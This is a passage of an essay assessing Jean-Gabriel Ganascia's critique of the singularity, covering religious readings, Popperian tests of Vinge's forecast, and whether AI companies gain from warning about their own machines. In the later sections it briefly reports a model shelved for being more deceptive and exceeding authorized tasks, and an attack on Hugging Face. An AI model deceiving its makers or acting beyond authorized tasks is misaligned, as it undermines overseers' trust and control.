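The article *Le transhumanisme est-il une gnose ?* says that critics who call transhumanists gnostics rarely explain why. It uses Jonas's account to examine two transhumanist ideas that seem gnostic, the rejection of the body and the singularity. It concludes that transhumanism does bring religion to mind but is difficult to regard as a gnosis. This seems right, because Kurzweil regards the body as poor equipment, not as a prison built by a hostile power, and he wants engineers to improve the universe rather than help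 anyone escape from it. The mother in Ganascia's novel isn't a gnostic either, since the first thing she wants after death is a better body. Gnostics are also saved by knowledge itself, whereas a transhumanist who understands the singularity perfectly still has to wait for the technology.

The article suggests neo-Joachimism instead of gnosis. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian abbot, divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and expected the third age to begin on earth. Some of his followers settled on the year 1260. Kurzweil similarly divides the history of the universe into six epochs and expects people to reach the last two through developments within history. Joachimism matches his account more closely than gnosis does, and both include a predicted date.

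The answer depends largely on how broadly one defines the religious term. In *Cybergnosis*, Martinjak (2025) treats Gnosticism as a universal human longing for transcendent knowledge rather than a movement of one period. Under that definition, one can easily find gnosis in digital technology, but one could find it almost as easily in astronomy, so we can learn little about the singularity in particular from the resemblance. Some historians of early Christianity doubt that the ancient groups called Gnostic had enough in common to share a name.

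### The charge of pseudo-science

To call something pseudo-science is to accuse its proponents of claiming the authority of science without accepting its standards. A resemblance to religion doesn't establish this. Most religious people don't claim that their faith is a scientific theory, and someone who sells a miracle diet as science may not be religious.

The charge that the singularity is a religious story presented as science may not apply to every version of it. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) defines a singularity as a combination of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He concludes that "pulp" singularities are not scientific hypotheses and that some other versions are implausible or incoherent. He still finds merit in some of the debate's arguments, and he thinks the risks of AI come from indifference to people rather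 than malevolence.

On Le blog de Benari, Ben-Ari calls Kurzweil one of the "popes" of a new science. He objects that Kurzweil's chart of accelerating key events leaves out the mass extinctions, which Ben-Ari dates to 445, 370, 250, 200 and 66 million years ago, with another about 13,000 years ago. The gaps between the first five are 75, 120, 50 and 134 million years, with no steady acceleration.

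Kurzweil could reply that his chart records innovations, not disasters, and that new forms of life spread after each extinction. But then he has to explain how he chose the innovations. Choosing many recent events and few ancient ones can make the intervals shrink, and people know far more about recent events anyway. Ben-Ari's objection is therefore a good argument against the chart, but it has no bearing on a forecast based on how well machines perform today.

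Leroux and Larivée make the broadest case. They argue that borrowing the word "singularity" from mathematics makes an idea from science fiction look scientific, and that believers treat computing power, intelligence, morality and consciousness as one thing. They also accuse believers of assuming continuity to predict a rupture. They then measure the doctrine against Thomas Kuhn's, Robert Merton's and Karl Popper's accounts of science.

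#### Kuhn: will there be a last paradigm?

Leroux and Larivée object to the singularity believers' idea of a final paradigm because it would end the paradigm shifts that Kuhn described.

Believers in the singularity who expect a final scientific paradigm aren't pseudo-scientists for that reason. Kuhn described how science has changed in the past. A prediction that this pattern will end may be wrong, but making it doesn't violate the scientific method.

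Kuhn's account of pseudo-science makes a better test. He argued that astrologers' predictions could fail, but that astrologers had no puzzles to work on when they did. When an astronomer's prediction failed, the astronomer could adjust an instrument or recalculate an orbit. Forecasting the singularity was closer to astrology when the only response to a missed date was to choose a later one. Forecasters can now also check whether computing, spending or training methods departed from their assumptions.

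#### Merton: do believers want it too much?

In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton listed disinterestedness among the norms of science. Leroux and Larivée take this to mean that scientists should be guided by a desire for knowledge rather than by personal interest or reward. They find an almost religious zeal in people who believe in the singularity and seem to think that enough belief will make it happen. They also compare the achievements of AI with miracle cures. A person who recovers from an incurable disease may credit prayer, but no number of such recoveries proves that a god caused them. Similarly, they write, a series of impressive machines doesn't prove that a machine will improve itself forever.

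The comparison with miracles is a fair warning about extrapolation. It describes the evidence less well, because engineers can repeat their results and often know which change produced an improvement, which nobody can do with a miracle.

As a test of pseudo-science, disinterestedness works badly if it concerns motives. Plenty of good scientists have been vain, ambitious or obsessed with one idea. Merton knew this, and he didn't think that scientists were unusually unselfish. He thought that science controls self-interest by making scientists answer to expert colleagues who can check their results. On this reading, the question is whether outsiders can check what forecasters of the singularity say. They can check Vinge's essay and Kurzweil's charts. They can check much less of what AI companies report about their own unpublished models, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence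 its investigators considered most informative. (Whether the companies gain from such warnings is a separate matter.)

#### Popper: can the forecast fail?

Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be false. Leroux and Larivée use psychoanalysis as their example of a theory that fails this test, because its defenders treat every case as a confirmation. They think the singularity is similar. Its supporters offer uploaded minds, enhanced bodies and conscious robots as versions of it, and the term loses its meaning if it covers everything. They also ask why believers disagree about the event's form and date if the predictions are so precise.

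Disagreement doesn't make a forecast unscientific. If one geologist expects an eruption this year and another expects it in ten years, each has made a claim that could turn out false. The complaint that the singularity takes many forms is stronger. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence and gave their number as a further reason for confidence. That was reasonable, since an event that can happen in any of four ways is at least as likely as one that can happen in only one of them. But it is also harder to show that none of the four has happened.

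Whether there is a date makes the biggest difference. Let E(t) mean that the singularity happens in year t. The undated claim is

there is some t for which E(t).

However long people wait, the event could still come the following year, so no observation can contradict this. The dated claim is

there is some t, no later than T, for which E(t).

A forecast that an event will happen by a given date is false if the date passes without the event. Such a forecast is therefore refutable in Popper's sense, provided that people can agree on whether the event has happened.

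### Did Vinge's forecast fail in 2023?

In October 2024, Ganascia told Visionary Marketing that the early science-fiction writers who mentioned the singularity, including Vinge, had predicted it for 2023. "Now, clearly, it's not here yet," he said, unless we have all been downloaded onto machines without knowing it.

Vinge presented his paper at a symposium at the end of March 1993. He wrote in the abstract that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly after that. Thirty years from the symposium is March 2023, which is presumably where Ganascia got his date. But in the abstract Vinge predicted only that the means would exist by then, not that the human era would already have ended.

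In the body of the paper, Vinge wrote that he expected greater-than-human intelligence itself to be created within thirty years. He then cited the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To avoid the ambiguity of a relative date, Vinge gave calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." In 2003 he added that he still found the range reasonable.

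Leroux and Larivée give a different account, in which Vinge predicted the singularity for 2023 and soon moved the limit to 2030. That would resemble a prophet postponing the end of the world, but Vinge didn't move the date. Both dates appear in the same paragraph of his 1993 text, and he repeated the same range ten years later. Leroux and Larivée also write that Kurzweil recently moved his prediction from 2045 to 2030, but the news story they cite is about immortality, and he kept 2045 for the singularity in his 2024 book.

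Ganascia's remark is therefore half right. Nobody had created a machine with greater-than-human intelligence in Vinge's sense by March 2023, so the thirty-year prediction failed. Vinge's range hadn't expired when Ganascia spoke, and in December 2026 it still has about four years left. Vinge gave the range to make the thirty-year prediction more precise, so it is fairer to judge him by the range.

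Passing 2030 without the event wouldn't strictly refute Vinge either, because he said only that he would be surprised. But even an uncertain forecast can gain or lose credibility, and this outcome would count against his. Suppose he gave the event a 90 per cent chance of happening within his range and a sceptic gave it 10 per cent. If 2030 passes without it, Vinge will have given that outcome a 10 per cent chance and the sceptic 90 per cent, so the result favours the sceptic nine to one. If the event happens in time, the result favours Vinge by the same ratio.

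Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, but none was. This shows that a claim about the singularity can turn out wrong, though it doesn't prove that he reasoned badly, since he claimed only that the odds were better than even.

The weak point in Vinge's forecast is its vague definition of the event, rather than the date. By late 2026, machines have proved theorems that the best human specialists had failed to prove, yet people still set the priorities at OpenAI and often have to step in. A supporter could say that greater-than-human intelligence has already arrived in mathematics, while a critic could deny that it has arrived at all. Vinge's other routes to superhuman intelligence make the definition even less clear. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score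 on any written intelligence test in existence. If that combination counts as superhuman, the event he forecast had already happened when he wrote.

He did say what should follow: a runaway in which superhuman minds create still greater ones on a shorter time scale. That would be easier to recognize. He thought the strongest argument against the singularity was that engineers might have enough hardware and still fail to organize it into a superhuman mind. In that case, people would see larger and larger software projects fail, and the effectiveness of software would grow only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each tenfold increase in hardware effectiveness would add only the same fixed amount to software effectiveness. He recommended watching progress with large software projects and progress in applying biological models to massively parallel systems.

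The second trend has developed as Vinge expected, since neural networks are loosely based on biology and run on massively parallel chips. He could have been wrong about it, and he told readers where to look for evidence, which a doctrine with an answer for everything doesn't do. Of all the writers on the singularity, he has one of the strongest claims to pass Popper's test, although he also wrote the most vividly about the end of the human era. A single essay can therefore invite the religious comparison without deserving the charge of pseudo-science.

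### Does it matter where an idea comes from?

The main objection to calling the singularity a religious story is that the resemblance doesn't show it to be false. In 1931 the Belgian physicist Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it resembled the biblical creation story, but later observations convinced nearly all cosmologists that the universe had expanded from a hot, dense state. An idea's appearance in fiction doesn't show it to be false either. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which Leo Szilard read the year before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

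In *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique*, Kammerer (2013) accepts the comparison with religion. He argues that an atheist who believes only in the material universe should take seriously the possibility of a "theogony", the coming into existence of a god or at least a godlike being. Denying that a god exists or has ever existed does not rule out that people will build something with comparable powers. One can think this very unlikely, but Kammerer already acknowledges the resemblance to theology in his title, so pointing it out is no argument against him.

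Ganascia can reply that he offers the comparison as an explanation, not a refutation. If his other arguments show that the evidence is poor, the appeal of an old story could plausibly explain why people believe the forecast anyway. Lawfare's review of a book by Adam Becker suggests the same about the industry's leaders, whose hopes of defeating death and settling the galaxy long predate the technology they now work on. Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Artificial Religion*, also connects ideas about AI with Western religious narratives and with needs that nearly everyone has.

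Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes Way of the Future, a religion founded by Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who had made a fortune from self-driving vehicles. He filed papers to register it as a church with the US tax authorities, and stated that it would worship "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". His church shows that the religious reading is not just an invention of critics, though it is poor evidence of what other engineers believe.

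The explanation also affects how much weight to give to famous believers. Suppose that a physicist would endorse the forecast with a probability of 33 per cent if it were true and 3 per cent if it were false. Learning that she endorses it then multiplies the odds in its favour by 11. If the story is so appealing that she would endorse it with a probability of 30 per cent even if it were false, her endorsement multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Ganascia's comparison is thus a reason to discount the fact that Hawking or Gates was worried, but not any argument they might offer, since anyone can examine an argument without knowing who first thought of it.

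Leroux and Larivée have another explanation for the belief. They argue that the public no longer reasons well enough to resist it. They cite studies of English schoolchildren in which the share who had mastered reasoning about proportions fell from about 20 per cent in 1976 to 5 per cent in 2006, and the share who could control variables in an experiment fell from about 24 to 12 per cent over a similar period. The decline is worrying if it is real, but it does little to explain the belief. The studies did not ask the children about the singularity, and its best-known advocates include mathematicians and engineers, who can reason about proportions.

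Disbelief in the singularity can also have comforting origins. Leroux and Larivée write that AI will always depend on people to keep improving, and that it still cannot find truly original solutions. The idea that people have something no other creature can share is at least as old as the hope of immortality, and its religious roots are as strong. Its age doesn't show that it is false either. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are a much better reason to reject the claim about originality.

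### Two other readings of the myth

The journalist Will Douglas Heaven compares AGI with a conspiracy theory instead of a religion. Guillaud (2025), in *Intelligence artificielle générale*, reports his argument for French readers. Heaven looks for three ingredients:

- a scheme flexible enough to keep people believing when things don't go as planned;
- a better future that depends on believers uncovering hidden truths;
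- a hope of rescue from the horrors of this world.

He finds nearly all of this in AGI, though he concedes that it isn't exactly a conspiracy theory.

Heaven also tells how the term became respectable. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg discussed it when most people would have considered such a machine a joke. Goertzel used it as the title of a book in 2006 and organized a conference in 2008, and Legg took it to DeepMind, which he co-founded. Heaven says that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then popularized the idea in 2014. This history shows that persistent individuals contributed more to the term's success than any discovery did. But new scientific ideas also spread through books, conferences and determined enthusiasts.

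Heaven's best point is that nobody can refute a claim about AGI if its meaning changes whenever a predicted date passes. He compares those who keep announcing dates to numerologists. This is Popper's complaint again, and the remedy is again to say in advance what would count for or against the claim. But Heaven goes too far when he says that evidence can play no part because AGI is hypothetical. Engineers use evidence to argue about bridges that haven't been built. Conspiracy theorists also usually believe that powerful people are hiding the truth, whereas the heads of AI companies talk about AGI openly and often. Heaven was writing in October 2025, before the proofs of the following year. Those results don't establish that AGI is near, but someone who regarded the whole idea as a delusion would have had little reason to expect them.

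In *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, Gabriel Azaïs reads the singularity as an allegory of the present rather than a millenarian story, and thinks that critics who treat it as a failed prophecy misunderstand it. He follows Jacques Ellul, a twentieth-century French thinker who argued that technology had become a system with its own direction, which people serve more than they steer. For Azaïs, the machine that escapes its makers represents this system. He considers whether machines will replace people a false question. He fears instead that people will come to act like machines, as institutions break down thinking, speaking and deciding into tasks that a computer can handle.

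This puts Azaïs at odds with Ganascia, who wants to keep AI as a scientific discipline separate from the legend of the artificial being. Azaïs replies that they can't be separated. Satellite navigation, chatbots and skin cancer detection have little in common as techniques, and he thinks the myth unites them as one field called "artificial intelligence". Ganascia concedes something close to this in The UNESCO Courier, where he writes that the term was probably coined to make a striking impact. But a myth can help a field get its name and its money without affecting whether its programs work, and a dermatologist can test a program that detects skin cancer without considering the myth.

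Azaïs adds that debunking the singularity is risky, because arguments against it add to its fascination. He may be right that a book called *Le mythe de la singularité* makes more people think about the singularity. As a general claim, though, this has the defect that Leroux and Larivée find in psychoanalysis, because both belief and criticism would confirm the myth's power. The allegorical reading also doesn't help anyone judge whether to expect superhuman machines by 2030. It can illuminate the present even if the singularity never happens, but Vinge meant his forecast literally.

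## Do technology companies gain from warning about their own machines?

In French, a *pompier pyromane*, or arsonist firefighter, is someone who makes a problem worse and then offers to solve it. According to Leroux and Larivée, Ganascia applies the term to people who warn about AI while investing in it.

The image of the arsonist firefighter is awkward for Ganascia, because a real arsonist starts a real fire, which someone still has to put out. If machines pose no threat to humanity's existence, the people he accuses are more like someone who raises a false alarm. The image works better if the fire is the companies' own power rather than rebellious machines. This reading fits Leroux and Larivée's claim that the giants of the industry warn us about their creations, and not about themselves, so that we will trust them. Ganascia's interviews suggest that he sees it this way too.

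### Three motives

According to Leroux and Larivée, Ganascia proposed three motives in 2017: human excess, publicity and political gain.

Excess (*démesure*) is the only one of the three that involves no calculation, because someone who thinks the machines have no limits would make the same predictions even if he gained nothing from them. Ganascia told Visionary Marketing in 2024 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks this way because he is fascinated by the machines, like many engineers at the big digital companies.

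The publicity motive is easier to understand, since warning that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. *Les prophètes de l'IA* (Prévost, 2024) describes start-ups selling investors an AI so intelligent that it could save or annihilate us. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) and *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) make the same case about the warnings of autumn 2026.

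Ganascia discussed the political side in an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, and said he had raised the alarm about it in the book. He thinks the big digital companies are trying to take over the main functions of the state: internal security, finance, justice and defence. He finds European states extremely vulnerable to this. He doesn't believe in a conspiracy, and he dislikes the acronym GAFA (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon) because it suggests a coalition when the companies are rivals. He calls the result a "new feudalism", with many competing powers. He thinks Europeans are watching for the wrong danger, because their memory of Nazism and Stalinism leads them to guard their data against an all-powerful central state.

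Facebook's plan for a currency called Libra, announced in 2019, fits this description well, but regulators objected and the project collapsed within three years. States evidently kept more power over finance than the word "feudalism" suggests.

Leroux and Larivée add that a company loses almost nothing by raising a false alarm. They compare the singularity to the millennium bug and say that if nothing happens, most people will be relieved and nobody will be angry. The bug is a poor example for their purpose, because a quiet outcome may mean either that the warning was false or that people acted on it, and the bug was real. Many programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900, and programmers spent years correcting them.

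### "Sam Altman, in fact, is the danger!"

By October 2024, Ganascia was naming people rather than companies. He told Visionary Marketing that when Altman says machines are going to take over, he really means that the experts understand AI, the public doesn't, and the public should leave everything to them. He accused Altman of hiding his intentions behind a smokescreen, then made the remark quoted above. He also repeated his objection to Elon Musk's brain implants, saying that Musk's control over our heads would be "the worst dictatorship we've ever imagined".

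He described Altman as both a sincere enthusiast and a man hiding his intentions. One person can be both, but the two descriptions lead us to expect different behavior. A sincere enthusiast would keep making the same predictions when they became bad for business, while a man hiding his intentions would drop them.

This fear is also in tension with Ganascia's doubts about the singularity. Altman can be dangerous in the way Ganascia describes only if OpenAI's machines are very capable. They must also obey, since an owner gains little power from machines that ignore him. The two fears are compatible, but a company that gets better at controlling its machines could reduce the danger Ganascia dismisses while increasing the political danger he fears.

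### The accusation in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. RTL's *Dario a raison* (2026) reported that Altman and Musk, the two men Ganascia had warned about, quickly agreed.

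Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill other people, which is close to Ganascia's position. Other critics went further. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in Prospect, attributed the story of destruction to the industry itself. In the French trade-union magazine NVO, Clément Pouré argues that the belief that AI will kill us all allows the tech giants to steer democratic debate and influence regulation (*Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans*, 1 October 2026). The standfirst also describes the belief as one that research has tirelessly refuted. Ganascia's main argument doesn't support that claim, since showing that a forecast lacks evidence doesn't refute it.

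The same suspicion is popular on the American right. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the alarm a political ploy. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated". In November, Amodei published a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen's December column, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Pouré and Sacks have much the same fear, that the companies will shape the rules, but they would probably disagree about how many rules there should be.

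### Who would gain from Amodei's rules?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, which may then use its rules to keep competitors out. VandeHei and Allen stress how unusual it is for businesses to beg for limits. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes them and adds that perhaps the companies just want to cement their position.

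Amodei's plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. Suppose this costs every company $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue, while a company with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Regulation usually protects large companies in this way, so Sacks has a point here. His argument would be weaker if the law covered only companies training the most powerful models, because few small companies can afford to do that anyway.

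The plan would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each generation would otherwise take six months, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about nine. A wait that applies to every American laboratory wouldn't change their ranking, but it would give foreign competitors time to catch up. It would be odd for a leading company to want this if it cared only about its market position.

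Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training. That would give officials power over Anthropic's main business when one of the president's advisers was accusing the company of scheming. Anthropic might hope to influence those officials later, but the risk would be considerable. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders also demanded that laboratories prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. This could favour OpenAI, depending on who judges the proof.

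### Does the motive explain the warnings?

The warnings about AI began outside the technology industry. Good attached his proviso about a docile machine in 1965, when there was hardly any AI industry. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) points out that the modern argument came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that philosophers and scientists such as David Chalmers and Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. Ball is therefore wrong if he means that the industry invented the danger to make money, though he may be right that it now warns of the danger more loudly than anyone else.

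Academics can also gain from warning about AI. They sell books and compete for grants, and Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety in 2015. But some have given up money or position to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made much of today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the risks.

The employees' motives are harder to assess. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They signed about six weeks before Amodei's September call, so they weren't simply following him. Many employees own shares in their companies, and hype could raise the value of those shares. The signers also asked for tools rather than an immediate halt, so the letter was a fairly low-risk way to express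 concern.

Coxon's resignation is better evidence, because he left his job and accused his employer of irresponsibility. Sacks's suggestion that someone orchestrated it shows how the motive theory can become impossible to refute. If both praise from employees and an angry resignation are publicity, nothing an employee does could count against the theory. Sacks would need evidence of the arrangement, such as messages or payments.

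If a company's warnings are only marketing, it is unlikely to act on them when that would be expensive. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. Delaying a flagship product costs money, so the decision is some evidence that the warnings are more than marketing. The evidence is weak, though, because business customers wouldn't want an agent that lies and exceeds its instructions, and a company with no interest in humanity's future might have made the same decision. OpenAI also had a successor,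 GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November.

The warnings were slow to bring political rewards. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described them as running into "political intransigence" in Washington. In October, Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reported that politicians had come to see AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". This doesn't rule out that the executives were seeking influence, since their plan may have failed. But if they cared only about influence, they would have had good reason to change the subject by then, and in December they were still asking for limits. Their persistence fits sincere fascination, the first of Ganascia's three motives, better than the other two. It is also what one would expect if their own test results worried them.

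Publicity remains a plausible partial explanation for the warnings. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, about six weeks after Amodei's call, and investors were surely listening. The publicity motive may explain why executives choose dramatic words, as Amodei did when he warned, according to Franzen, that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. It is a much weaker explanation of why people with nothing to sell had been worried for decades.

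### What a motive can discredit

If a company would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is almost no evidence either way. A famous physicist's endorsement means little for the same reason if the appeal of the story would have won her over anyway. The companies' profit from a warning is therefore a good reason to ignore it, but no reason to believe the opposite. Someone who gave the danger one chance in five before hearing Altman should still give it one chance in five afterwards, however selfish his reasons.

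To go further, a critic would have to show that companies are *less* likely to warn when the danger is real. One argument for this draws on the tobacco industry. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) recalls that the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and, faced with scientific findings against smoking, decided to keep asking for more research. If companies with a harmful product usually spread doubt about the harm, perhaps a company that advertises the harm knows that there isn't any. This argument is weaker because the AI companies have offered more than prophecies. The attack on Hugging Face in July hit another company's computers, and METR's investigators confirmed the basic facts.

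A company's motive can discredit its testimony, but it doesn't refute its arguments. A chess program beats people without wanting anything, and this is true whether a philosopher or Altman points it out. In 2009 Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported a law that put cigarettes under the control of the US Food and Drug Administration. Rivals complained that the law would protect Marlboro's lead. They may well have been right, but the company's motive had no bearing on the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer.

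The distinction is less clear in practice, since many arguments about AI contain a premise that only the companies can check. When Anthropic reports how much of its research Claude leads, its interest matters, but outside access matters more, as with Merton's norm of disinterestedness. Interested speakers also choose which arguments to make. A company may give ten sound reasons to fear a rogue machine and never mention its own market power, which listeners will miss even if they check all ten. This point about selection is the most useful part of Ganascia's suspicion. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) sensibly conclude from such suspicion that the calls to slow down may be self-serving, but that dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

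### The same charge against the sceptics

A year after Ganascia's book, the risk researcher Seth Baum raised the opposite concern in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He called scepticism politicized when people voice it in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. He thought most scepticism about superintelligence so far had been honest, but he expected this to change, because large companies could have a strong profit motive to play down the danger and avoid regulation. He cited tobacco, global warming and industrial chemicals as precedents. He also expected the tactic to work well, since the subject is so uncertain and a company could easily find sincere sceptics to quote.

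Technology executives may also gain from dismissing such warnings. Fortune (2023) reported that Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, called fears about AI a "moral panic" and warned against regulating too early. *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024) reported that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, called his competitors' fascination with AGI "very religious". Ganascia makes the same comparison but has no competing product to sell. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and then founded AMI Labs, says he has no fear of extinction and thinks Amodei is deluded, as Developpez.com reported in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. All three executives may believe what they say, but they also had reasons to want light regulation. Meta and Mistral have given away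 the weights of many of their models, and strict licensing could make that difficult.

Baum didn't foresee that some of the leading companies would do the reverse. Kayser-Bril thinks they have abandoned the tobacco strategy on AI and now flood the debate with warnings about future risks, although he notes that Meta and YouTube still say the evidence is weak when people accuse them of designing addictive products. So companies in the same industry, all hoping to make money from AI, have said opposite things about its dangers. A defender of the motive theory can reply that market leaders want rules and challengers don't. But then the theory only predicts which side a company will take, and a company's market position doesn't show which side is right.

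Baum's charge hardly applies to Ganascia, a university researcher who wants the public to be much more suspicious of digital companies. A company could still quote his claim that the danger is a myth and leave out what he says about the people who own the machines.

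## How was the book received?

Most of the people who wrote about *Le mythe de la singularité* agreed with it, and few examined its arguments. The fullest press review that is easy to find is *Intelligence artificielle* (Henne, 2017), which appeared in Le Monde's book supplement. It also covers *Des robots et des hommes* by Laurence Devillers, another professor of computer science. Amnesty International's Belgian section reprinted the review in May 2017 as a topic for its local discussion groups. Reviews in the French journals Futuribles and Lectures are hard to find, though the journals may have published some.

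Henne's only complaint, a half-joking one, is that readers may feel a little let down by the return to reality, because part of us would rather tremble while experts predict the end of *Homo sapiens*. She otherwise reports Ganascia's case approvingly. In her account, the "merchants of catastrophe" all predict that today's "weak" AI will become "strong" AI, which is conscious and sets the rules and purposes of its own behaviour. Ganascia replies that nothing in current research justifies expecting this.

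Henne doesn't ask whether all the forecasters predict this. I. J. Good did not predict it, since he never required his ultraintelligent machine to be conscious or to choose its own purposes. If Henne reports the book accurately, Ganascia attributes to every forecaster a claim that only some of them make.

She also explains why Ganascia thinks the prophecies do harm. Devillers worries that talk of future machines hides present problems, such as vulnerable people becoming too attached to care robots. Ganascia worries that people give up responsibility by hiding behind "a single scenario presented as inevitable". This criticism fits Vinge, who thought the singularity would happen if it could, but not the people who have since asked governments to slow AI down, because their request implies that they think a slowdown is possible.

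Henne quotes the phrase *charité ensorcelée*, "bewitched charity", from the book's conclusion. Ganascia uses it for companies that warn about AI to present themselves as benefactors who can at best steer an unstoppable technology towards the common good. This is a better image than the arsonist firefighter because it shows what the companies gain. People who believe the technology is coming anyway have no reason to ask whether the companies should be building it.

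Ben-Ari was warmer still, calling the book "a happy event" and a cold shower for pseudo-scientists in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers*. But he spent most of his short post on his own objections to Kurzweil. Besides the mass extinctions, he cited a study suggesting that life expectancy is growing more slowly, which he thought undermined the promise of immortality. Believers in that promise expect new technology to break the trend, so a slowdown wouldn't trouble them much. His post shows that at least one eminent biologist was glad to see an AI researcher make this critique, but he didn't test Ganascia's reasoning.

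### What philosophers did with it

The French online review La Vie des idées mentioned the book at least twice in 2018, both times while reviewing something else. Deprez (2018), in *Humain, transhumain*, cited it as an example of the "more or less indignant or ironic" responses to transhumanism. He then remarked that transhumanism had rarely received a properly philosophical analysis, and evidently didn't count Ganascia's book as one. This is a little unfair, since the book's main target is a forecast.

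Deprez was reviewing a study by Gilbert Hottois, a Belgian philosopher with some sympathy for transhumanism. Hottois rejects the comparison with eschatology, which is central to Ganascia's case. He argues that transhumanists want improvements that nobody has defined in advance and that have no final stage, so the future they imagine includes no paradise or end of history.

Deprez wasn't convinced. He asked how Kurzweil's immortal humans of 2045, or Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence might destroy humanity, differ from a religious prophecy. Kurzweil is a good example because he predicts a rupture and gives a date for it. Bostrom is a worse one because he describes a risk that people could reduce, although biblical prophecies of doom were sometimes conditional too, as when God spared Nineveh after it repented. Hottois's argument works for transhumanists who only want to keep improving,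 but not for those who announce a date.

In *Intelligence, Still Artificial*, Fournier (2018) listed Ganascia's book among the "important scientific studies" of 2017 but said no more about it. The mention comes in a paragraph on how much attention AI was getting in France, where the government had just asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to design a national AI strategy.

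The book reviewed there, by the philosopher Catherine Malabou, contrasts with Ganascia's. In 2004 Malabou had distinguished sharply between the human brain, which experience can reshape, and the synthetic brain, which she thought lacked this plasticity. By 2017 she had withdrawn the distinction, partly because of chips modelled on the connections between neurons. She also argued that "automatism" covers both spontaneous and involuntary movement, and that intelligence depends on habits it can interrupt.

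Ganascia describes what "autonomous" machines do as automatic. If Malabou is right that people are partly automatic too, calling a machine automatic doesn't settle whether it has any freedom. But her argument doesn't show that machines choose their own ends. Ganascia already accepts that machines modify themselves, and a system may be able to interrupt a habit without choosing its own purpose. Fournier thought Malabou believed AI's promises too easily.

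*Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (Dumouchel, 2019), an English-language philosophy paper, cites the book only in a footnote. It cites page 75 for AI's founding conjecture that machines can simulate every aspect of intelligence.

Dumouchel goes further in his own argument, pointing out that human and artificial intelligence are each a loose collection of abilities, not a single faculty. No universal scale can therefore rank one above the other as a whole, and one can only compare particular abilities, such as diagnosing a cancer. For this reason, he thinks that whether AI can surpass us is a bad question. Machines do some things better than we do, which is why people build them. He dismisses the fear that a superintelligent entity will enslave or eliminate us as "opium for the people".

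Good's definition survives this argument. Suppose h_i is the best human performance at activity i, and m_i is the machine's performance at the same activity. Good's machine is one for which

m_i > h_i for every i.

Each comparison concerns one activity, as Dumouchel allows, and nobody has to add the results together. Some activities may be hard to score, but that is a smaller problem. His argument does count against Kurzweil's claim that machine intelligence will be a billion times more powerful than ours, because that claim depends on a total score. It also explains why people can't agree whether the machines of 2026 are "smarter than us". The machines do better than people at some activities and worse at others, and there is no common scale for combining the results.

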